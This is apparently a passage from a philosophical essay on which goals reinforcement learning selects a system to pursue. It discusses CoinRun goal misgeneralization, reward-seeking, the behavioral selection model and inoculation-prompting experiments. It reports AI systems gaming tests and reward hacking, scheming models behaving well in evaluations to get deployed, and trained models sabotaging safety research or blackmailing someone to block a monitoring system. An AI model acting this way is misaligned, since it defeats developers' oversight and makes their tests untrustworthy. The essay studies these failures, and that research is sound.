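Whether this gives the model a goal in Butlin's sense depends on what we count as one output. If an output is a whole answer, and the exchange ends there, the task resembles a bandit problem. If an output is a single token, each output changes the next input, and training gives early tokens credit for a score received at the end. The second description seems better, because a model produces its answers token by token.

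The case is clearer when developers train models on tasks with many steps. A model might open a file, change some code and run it, and receive a reward only if the program works. Opening the file earns no reward itself, but training can strengthen the tendency to open it because doing so makes the later steps possible, as with the door in the game. The training program need not represent these connections explicitly, since Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, which only averages the total reward that followed each action. His reason for denying that language models have goals therefore no longer applies to models trained this way.

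### What a language model's states represent

In teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its function, so if training gives functions to a model's internal states, it might also make them represent something. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a model can represent things outside language even if it was trained only on text. They say an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

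They think text provides the information, because the things people write about influence what they write. The connection is indirect, but so are many human connections to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish what a model does immediately, which is predict the next token, from what it achieves by doing so, to show that the states have the right function. Raters who rank answers are often told to prefer truthful ones. Training then favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. If the model later says something false, it has failed at one of its functions.

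*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view, that models learn only to predict tokens throughout training, even when human feedback determines the correct answer. This describes pretraining well, but it is less accurate about reinforcement learning, where the score need not depend on whether an answer matches existing text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can also be enough, because a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking what the text is about than by memorising sequences of words. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found internal activity that corresponded to the position of the pieces. When they altered this activity so that one of the opponent's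 pieces counted as the player's own, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

The experiment shows that the model uses this activity, which correlation alone would not show, but it does not settle what the activity represents. The list of moves completely determines the position in Othello, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated pattern in the list. Fodor's fly example raises the same problem, because it also involves properties that always occur together.

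*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues for lower candidates at both stages. It claims that pretraining gives a model states that represent which words tend to occur together, and that later training redirects those states towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that a model's connection to the world comes from its human raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms that evolved to feed and flee, and that it explains much less when the test is whether language is adequate.

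The objection about raters is strong. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers, and a false belief leads them to prefer the wrong answer in 50 cases. A model that always agreed with the raters would be rewarded every time, while one that always told the truth would be rewarded 950 times. Striking at inedible specks harmed the frog, but the model is rewarded for these 50 errors. A true answer earns nothing if the raters disbelieve it, so truth helps the model only by affecting what the raters believe.

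Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually believe true things because they are true, so the facts still help to explain which states training favoured. That is correct, but it leaves both "what is true" and "what raters believe" as candidates. In a footnote, they call traditional worries about the determinacy of content misguided, because they regard theories of content as scientific explanations. But the worry has a practical side here, because a model that repeats a misconception its raters shared has made a mistake only if the right candidate is "what is true".

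The stages of training could also leave a state with more than one function. Garson accepts that functions from different selection processes can conflict. His example is the brain's reward system, which may have evolved to pursue food and sex but may acquire the function of pursuing cocaine during a person's life. A model's state might likewise keep the function of predicting words after further training gives it the function of matching people's beliefs. Someone who counts only recent selection, as with the penguin's flippers, would say the later function replaces the earlier one.

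Raters matter less when the feedback comes from something else, such as a program that checks whether code works. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when robots are trained on a combination of images, language and movement, training selects some of the robots' internal states for helping to bring about results in the world. The argument is most convincing when the feedback depends on whether the robot succeeds, and less so when it depends on how closely the robot's movements match a recording. They also suggest that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts at all, because the model may track whatever matters for prediction or reward.

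### Functions that depend on use

Another response is to look for a model's functions in people's purposes for it rather than in its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions would then have the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict text.

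This seems to leave the chatbot's internal parts without functions, because its designers don't know what most of them do. According to the abstract, Hurshman's 2024 paper *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* argues that the components of opaque neural networks cannot get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

According to the abstract, a part gets its function from its contribution to the whole. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, so forming these structures was a function of the minerals, even though the Romans knew nothing about the structures. Likewise, a part of a chatbot has the function of carrying information about a subject if it helps the chatbot answer questions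 by carrying that information.

Like selected effects, deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. According to the abstract, they are also more useful than selected effects to researchers who study the insides of AI models. These researchers usually want to predict and prevent failures in current use, and a part of a model may now contribute to a task that played no role in training.

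A general theory of content would be circular if it based functions on intentions, as Artiga objected to Goode and Griffiths. Basing a machine's functions on human intentions need not be circular, provided that something else explains the content of those intentions. But it gives up Coelho Mollo and Millière's aim of showing that a model's states can be about the world independently of how people interpret them.

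A machine's deployment functions can change even if the machine doesn't, as those of Dennett's coin detector do when it moves to Panama. If one company uses a model to answer medical questions and another uses an identical copy to write fiction, a false statement about a drug may be a failure in one copy and not in the other, which seems reasonable. A harder case is a swindler who uses a chatbot to deceive people. On the abstract's definition, deceiving people becomes one of the chatbot's functions, and any part that makes it refuse interferes with that function, even if its developers trained it to refuse.

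The purposes of later users cannot explain why a part exists either. Training might strengthen a part because it helps the model please raters, and a company might later deploy the model to give accurate medical advice. The company could call the part defective when it produces flattering but false answers, but to find out why the model has that part, its engineers would still have to look at what training rewarded.

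## Which goal was a trained system selected to pursue?

If training can give a system functions, it can also leave them ambiguous. The standard example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that reached the coin also reached the end. The agent's history therefore fits several descriptions of what it was selected to do, including reaching the coin and reaching the end, just as the frog's history fits several descriptions. Moving a coin is easier than altering a fly, however, and when researchers moved it, they learned what the agent steers towards, which may differ from what it was selected to do.

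### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In each level, the character started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent's only input was the picture on the screen, and its only reward came from reaching the coin.

The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided obstacles competently. It collected the coin if the coin was in its way, but often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had the wrong goal.

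The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often an agent ran past it in the test. Placing it randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough to cut these failures to roughly a third.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment and compared the agent with a crude program that randomly switched between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. On 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, the trained agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time and the crude program 55.50 per cent. The small difference may be due only to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

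According to Koch and colleagues, the wrong goal only has to track the reward approximately in training for a system to learn it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the feedback in such cases is correct but fits more than one goal.

### Four candidates

There are at least four ways to describe what the agent was selected to do: reach the right-hand end, reach the coin, do whatever raises the score under the game's rules, or get reward, which is the number the training program uses to adjust the agent. Four things an agent might do after training show how these descriptions differ.

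| What the agent does | Right-hand end | Coin | Whatever raises the score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs past a coin to the end | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Stops at a coin halfway along | failure | success | success | success |
| Collects a gem halfway along, after a rule change makes gems score instead of coins | failure | failure | success | success |
| Changes the reward number in the computer's memory | failure | failure | failure | success |

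The CoinRun agent had no way of doing the last of these, but more capable systems might.

Armstrong and colleagues state the problem formally for the first two candidates. Let R be a reward function that gives 1 for reaching the coin, and R′ one that gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, R = R′, so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other. On the new levels, the two functions differ, and the agent's policy is close to optimal for R′ but not for R. The agent's training scores could not have revealed this, because they would have been the same under either function.

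### What the frog proposals imply

Engineers can rerun an agent's training with a different game, whereas philosophers can only imagine how frogs would have evolved among red triangular flies. If the coin had always been at the left-hand end, training would presumably have produced an agent that ran left, so the counterfactual test favours the coin over the right-hand end. But if gems had earned the reward instead of coins, training would have produced an agent that reached gems. The test therefore favours "whatever raises the score" over the coin, and by a similar comparison it favours reward over both. Goode and Griffiths moved from flies to fitness-enhancing things in the same way.

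The agents trained with some randomly placed coins are real examples of such reruns. They show what a different training history produces, but they are different agents with different weights, so it is hard to see why their behaviour should determine the function of the original agent.

Sober's narrower question keeps the agent the same and changes only the game. Training would not have strengthened running to the right if the coin had earned no reward, and running to the right would have earned less if the coin had usually been somewhere else. The coin's reward and its position therefore both contributed to success, like the nutrients and the appearance of the frog's prey. But the coin would have earned the same reward without the wall behind it at the end of the level. Unless the agent used the wall as a landmark, touching it merely accompanied success, as the heart's thumping does.

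Under Neander's early rule, the candidate is a part's closest effect. The CoinRun network has two outputs. The policy chooses the next move, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. The training program uses the critic's estimates to adjust the policy. The policy's closest effect in the game is to move the character, usually to the right. Reaching the coin comes later and also depends on where the game has put it. The rule therefore gives a lower candidate than any of the four in the table.

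On her later theory, training can favour a response only to something the network can detect. The reward changed the agent's weights but was never an input, so her argument excludes it, just as it excluded nutrients for the frog. Her argument may also exclude the coin. Koch and colleagues found that the critic's estimates for 950 images were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. But the pixels that most affected the estimate sometimes included the coin, so the network may have been slightly sensitive to it.

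Millikan considers only past successes and asks what they required. Successful runs required contact with the coin, and contact with the wall contributed nothing, so her theory seems to favour the coin if the coin corresponds to the frog's food. We could also say that reward corresponds to food, and that the agent usually found reward in the coin as the frog usually found food in flies. In either case, the theory excludes the right-hand end.

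For Martínez, we should look for whatever kept the coin and the right-hand end together, which was a rule in the program that generated the levels. The kind would then be something like "coin at the end of a level", and neither a coin in the middle nor an end without a coin would fully belong to it. But a programmer can change such a rule in a moment, and it is doubtful that it can hold a kind together as reproduction does for peaches. Artiga's version does not help, because being a coin does not explain why something is on the right, and being on the right does not explain why it earns reward.

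If Bergman is right that there may be no single answer to which goal the agent was selected to pursue, an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level has succeeded in one respect and failed in another. Only an agent that neither gets the coin nor reaches the end of the level, for instance because it falls into the lava, has failed outright.

Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that treats the training history as ambiguous about the goal. Their algorithm compared the training levels with images from the new levels, which carried no reward information, and produced two reward functions. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other reaching the coin. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 per cent of the new levels. A person could add one bit of information missing from the training history by looking at a typical image for each function and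 choosing the coin. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the new levels.

| Proposal | What the agent was selected to do | Contested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test, applied once | reach the coin | we may stop after one comparison |
| Counterfactual test, applied repeatedly | get reward | general and specific descriptions are rivals |
| Closest effect | move right | the policy is the relevant part |
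| Sensitivity | respond to the end of the level | the network could not detect the coin |
| Benefit | reach the coin | the coin, not the reward, corresponds to food |
| Linking kind | reach a coin at the end of a level | a rule in a program can hold a kind together |
| No single answer | several of these | no further principle chooses between them |

Every answer depends on a contested assumption, although experiments could partly settle the one about sensitivity. If we went by the engineers' purposes, the answer would immediately be the coin, but only as the agent's deployment function.

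### What the agent steers towards

Even if we accept that the agent was selected to reach coins, this would not help us predict what it does when the coin moves, because it steers to the right. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, but it has no goal. On their definition, a system optimises only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

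Under Koch and colleagues' looser definition, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not it runs an internal search. This is closer to the learned goal that matters here, and experiments can make it more precise. "Reach the end wall" and "move right" predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so the researchers made a level with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall.

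Training history alone did not determine that the agent would learn to move right, because an agent that went to the coin would have earned just as much reward. Koch and colleagues suggest that moving right was simpler to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a summary of a discussion between two researchers, offers a possible explanation. A simple goal may fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more combinations of weights produce it and gradient descent is more likely to find one of them. The researchers present this as a guess and had not tested it.

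In another game, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, following colour rather than shape, even though its training history fits "yellow thing" and "gem" equally well.

### Selected for reproduction

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate the difference between a purpose and a goal. Selection favoured our ancestors for their inclusive fitness, but few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Koch and colleagues add that people pursue things like friendship, food and love, which correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment. A liking for high-calorie food was useful there but now often leads to obesity.

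Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. One weakness is that it assumes people were selected to reproduce. That is close to the highest-level description of what a trait was selected to be, a "fitness-enhancing thing", which Goode and Griffiths thought absurd as the only answer. On Papineau's account, the desire for food has the function of getting food into the stomach, so someone who overeats is satisfying a desire that is performing its function. Their goal differs from what they were selected for only if we describe selection in terms of fitness.

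The same is true of the CoinRun agent. If it was selected to reach the coin, it learned a different goal. But if it was selected to move right, it learned the goal it was selected for, and the researchers wanted something else. So we can say that a system's learned goal differs from what its designers wanted without deciding which candidate to accept, but we have to decide before we can say that it differs from what the system was selected to do.

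The analogy does show that selection can favour a motive because of its consequences without making anyone care about those consequences. This difference between what someone wants and why selection favoured wanting it need not be harmful. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) points out that the hunger we inherited from ancestral selection is now relatively cheap to satisfy. It suggests that unintended preferences in AI systems are dangerous mainly when the best way to satisfy them is to circumvent the developers' control.

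### Whether systems learn to seek reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argued against the view that reinforcement learning produces systems whose goal is reward, which can seem obvious because the training program maximises reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward over completing its task when it can't do both.

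Turner imagines an agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain place, which also contains the only red object. Selecting agents that get reward therefore also selects agents that reach the place and agents that reach red things. An agent that wanted reward would have no advantage over one that wanted to reach the place or one that wanted to reach red things, because all three would score equally well. Turner uses "selection for" more loosely than Sober, since redness may only have accompanied success rather than caused it, but his conclusion requires only that the three outcomes occur together.

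Turner also describes reward as strengthening the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It would strengthen a computation about reward only if one had already helped to produce the behaviour. Nobody expects the robot to start aiming for blue walls because it works in a blue room, and he thinks we need a specific reason to expect it to aim for reward.

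This argument fits the CoinRun agent well, because the agent's input contained no information about reward. It is weaker for other systems. Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with him and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models also learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, which may then strengthen any thoughts about reward they already have. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner says this makes him think reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he denies that models' frequent gaming of tests is evidence of it. If a model writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, its goal may be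 only to pass the tests.

### Helpful, pleasing or high-scoring

The same question applies to chat assistants, with more candidate goals. In training, a helpful answer usually pleases the rater, and an answer that pleases the rater usually scores well. An assistant might therefore learn to help the user, to please whoever judges the answer, or to get a high score. These goals lead to different behaviour when, for example, a user proud of a bad business plan asks for an opinion. An assistant that aims to help will explain what is wrong with the plan, while one that aims to please may praise it. One that aims for a high score will do whatever it expects the grader to reward.

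Researchers disagree about which of these describes current models. In the online discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), one writer argues that Anthropic's model Opus seems to obey an overpowering urge rather than pursue a goal such as satisfying the user or making a judge think the user is satisfied. Another replies that models are adapting to what they believe the grader wants. *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about future AI, adds candidates such as knowledge, power and resources, which are useful for many tasks. Researchers have begun to tell some of these candidates apart. OpenAI, for example, trained models on documents in which the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another.

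In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant can fit all of its user's past choices and still badly misjudge her preferences. The assistant looks at two flights Alice chose and finds weights for cost, number of stops and whether a flight is at night that explain her choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also predict both choices, because each time she took the only non-stop flight. If she next has to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day that costs 3 units and one by night that costs 9, an assistant using the second set of weights would pick the night flight, although Alice would prefer the day flight.

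| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Day, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

The assistant books the expensive night flight. Its past record was perfect because Alice's strong dislike of stops had determined both of her choices.

### Which motivations fit a training history

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a general way to find the candidate goals. They define a cognitive pattern as a computation inside a system that influences the system's actions. Training favours a pattern to the extent that the resulting actions increase the pattern's influence. A motivation is a pattern that promotes whatever actions the system believes will bring about a certain result.

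To compare motivations, they draw a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model. Higher reward gives the patterns behind the agent's actions more influence, including after the company deploys it. That influence can then have long-term effects on the world. The graph yields three kinds of motivation that training favours as strongly as possible:

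- **Fitness-seekers** want influence after deployment, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want some later result and seek influence as a means to it. A system that wants the world to contain more paperclips in the long run, for example, might behave well in training so that the company deploys it.
- **Kludges** are combinations of motivations that together earn maximum reward, such as wanting to pass the tests and wanting to please the second model.

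These motivations correspond to different stages of a chain, like the candidates for the antelope's haemoglobin. But the schemer's learned goal can be far from its function. A desire for paperclips could spread in training even if no paperclips existed there, because training would favour the good behaviour that the desire produced. On the selected-effects theory, making paperclips could not then be the system's function, because its past actions never had that effect.

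The goal the developers intended may fit the training history less well than any of the three. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty. Training then favours an agent that tries to pass tests, which passes all ten, over an agent that tries to write the program the user asked for, which passes nine. Developers can correct the test, or tell the agent during training that it should pass every test, so that following instructions earns the full reward.

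Mallen and Shlegeris allow that a system may end up with a motivation other than those training favours most strongly. Training is imperfect, and a system may never try some of the behaviour that would earn more reward. Some motivations may also be more likely to arise in the first place, for instance because they are simpler or because earlier training on human text encourages them. They compare the effect of training to updating a probability on evidence. If an intended motivation starts out ten times as likely as a test-passing one, and training favours the test-passing one by a factor of four, the intended motivation is still two and a half times as likely.

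Developers also test systems before deploying them, which creates further selection. They might offer a high reward for harmful behaviour to see how the system responds. A system that wants reward would accept and be detected, but one that wants to stay in use would refuse. Such tests may therefore favour schemers that avoid detection as well as systems with the intended motivation. *From personas to intentions* (2026) raises a similar concern that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motivations.

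A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), defends the model on the grounds that motivations matter because systems that behave identically in training may behave very differently afterwards. For example, a system that games tests because it wants reward might find new ways to get reward when it can, while one that learned a few narrow habits is less likely to do anything so unfamiliar.

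The follow-up also acknowledges that the model omits what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, which might be the main influence on those aims. Much of what people want comes from culture, and AI systems that share memories or communicate with one another may likewise acquire new motivations during deployment. Their training history would then explain less and less of what they pursue.

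## Can experiments show which goal training produced?

Researchers can test a trained system in new situations and repeat its training under different conditions, which they can't do with ancestral frogs. Tests alone reveal only the goal the system learned, as in CoinRun. To investigate what the system was selected to do, researchers have to change the training and see which changes affect the resulting system.

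### Early examples

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes several cases, including a game in which an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. The agent could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into them. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not make this mistake. Comparing the two agents shows that the length of the training games mattered, which testing the first agent alone could not have shown.

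In another game, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could see that it was losing points. The researchers changed only the test, so the experiment shows that the agent had learned to follow its partner, but not which features of its training were responsible.

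Similar mistakes can occur without any reward. The researchers showed the language model Gopher ten worked algebra problems with two unknowns each, in which the computer asks for their values and then gives the answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?"

According to the paper, when several solutions fit the training equally well, the outcome depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Later experiments have found other influences that developers can control.

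### One added sentence

Adding a single sentence to the training prompts can change what a language model learns from the same answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. But when the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question and left it out after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When they used an instruction to write in capitals instead, it answered in Spanish, with almost no capitals.

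Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change its general behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that before training, the model has a 1 per cent chance of answering in Spanish without the instruction and a 95 per cent chance with it. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct output. If we treat the choice of language as a single output, the error is −ln(0.01) = 4.6 without the instruction but −ln(0.95) = 0.05 with it, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct.

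On the selected-effects theory, the instruction therefore changes what training selects for as well as what the model learns. A general tendency to speak Spanish reduced the error when the instruction was absent, but would have reduced it very little when the instruction was present, because the model's existing tendency to follow instructions already produced Spanish. We couldn't discover this by counting correct answers, because "speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish if told to" fit all the inoculated examples equally well.

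Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the technique to training data with more familiar flaws. They trained the small model Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a maths problem, and the assistant praises the user and confirms the solution. The user was always right, so the examples fit both "agree with the user" and "agree with correct solutions". After ordinary training, the model tended to agree with wrong solutions too. It did so less often if the training prompts had included the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct."

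They also trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and all others had low ones. This is like CoinRun, with ambience in place of the right-hand wall. When they reversed the correlation in the test reviews, a model whose training prompts had stated the original correlation was much more accurate than one whose prompts had not.

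In most of these experiments, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, which fits the explanation in terms of surprise. But the method is sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective, and surprise doesn't obviously explain why.

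### Cheating that spreads

Both papers used supervised training. In reinforcement learning, a model may find its own ways of earning reward, including ones its developers did not intend, such as making a program exit before any test can run. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to misbehave in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes these models as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, though they still learned to hack.

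Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, along with hints about how to cheat, and rewarded it for passing the tests. They then measured its behaviour in other settings, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a system for monitoring it from being introduced, and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. They combined ten such measures into a score from 0 to 1. Five models trained without the added instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the instruction also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

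Both conditions used the same problems, tests and rewards, but they differed in whether cheating went against the model's instructions. A model that cheats without permission might learn to disregard what people want, while one that cheats with permission might learn only to do what the prompt allows. This explanation is plausible, but the result does not hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the instruction permitting cheating in the models they tested.

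*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on prompts with an added sentence suggesting that the test would pass. Both models cheated by exploiting the loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time in training, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the sentence.

### What a model brings to its training

If the same rewards can lead to different dispositions, part of the explanation must be what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob." In later training on capitalised Spanish answers, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but only because of the earlier training.

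Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied models that assigned trading voyages to crews in a fictional world. One possible motive was to follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with little recent work, and the other was to choose the cheapest crews. Both motives led to the same choice in all 8,192 training examples, so the feedback itself favored neither.

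Before this training, one copy of the model GLM-4.5-Air had read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another had read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers tested both copies on cases where the two motives conflict. They also repeated the training after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents.

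| Earlier documents | Behaviour measured | After ambiguous examples only | After 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | maximises profit | 92% | 46% |

The middle result is what we would expect if feedback favours neither motive and the model's earlier learning determines which one it adopts. The results in the last column come from varying the training, so they are also evidence about selection. A model that always followed the charter would have been right in 98 per cent of the examples, but wrong in 164 cases where a profit-maximiser was right. Those few cases were enough to favour the profit motive, much as a few randomly placed coins had been enough to favour the rival goal in CoinRun. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but they found the same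 sensitivity in models of other sizes.

The training method also mattered. In a version with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent when the next step was supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 per cent when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

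Earlier learning can be hard to override. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than without the documents. In a second experiment, the documents linked hacking with consequentialist ethics, the view that only the results of an action matter. Models that then learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers, although learning to hack without the documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, here the one between cheating and being a bad character. They tested one model at one scale, and more documents might have had a stronger effect.

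So the learned goal depends on the prompts used during training, the model's existing associations, the training method and, in part, chance. The feedback still matters, as the 164 examples show, but someone who knew only which outputs earned reward could not work out which goal the model would learn.

### Tests that a model can pass

To find out whether a model pursues its grader's approval or what its developers want, researchers need cases where the two differ. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases by changing what models believe (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to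 its supervisor.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

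The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. It can't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Some models also recognised the test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its behaviour looked like loyalty to users.

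A model may also behave well in tests without recognising them, because they don't resemble its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure computer code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer in the format of Python code, 25 per cent were misaligned.

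Inoculation can hide misbehaviour in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The trained models gave misaligned answers when later prompts told them to be truth-seeking or honest, but the original model did not. The team also trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies about trivia. When they restored the exact training instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own lies, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's lies.

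Asking a model about its motives is no more reliable. In the charter experiment, the model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crews endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that still followed it.

These results are a reason to be cautious about any list of tests, but they do not show that the learned goal is indeterminate. A model already has some probability of misbehaving on each untried prompt, and a further test could measure that probability.

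### Looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that researchers cannot get around misleading behaviour by reading a goal from the system itself. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate points from two clusters, but the clusters' locations differed between the tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, and the program did no better than guessing. Their explanation is that a single goal can correspond to many arrangements of weights.

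This is weak evidence about larger systems. Sorting points into clusters doesn't involve steering towards anything, so it is doubtful that the networks had goals. A network's weights also determine everything it does, so if networks trained on different tasks respond differently to the same points, their weights must contain a difference that anyone could find by running the networks. The program that read the weights therefore seems to have failed to detect it, a possibility Rajcic and Søgaard mention. And since they labelled each network by its training task, even a perfect result would have shown only which task the network was trained on, not what goal it had learned, which might be different.

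Their conceptual objection is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. To train a program to detect the mouse's goal, someone must first choose one of these as the label. The program's output can then show only how well that label fits.

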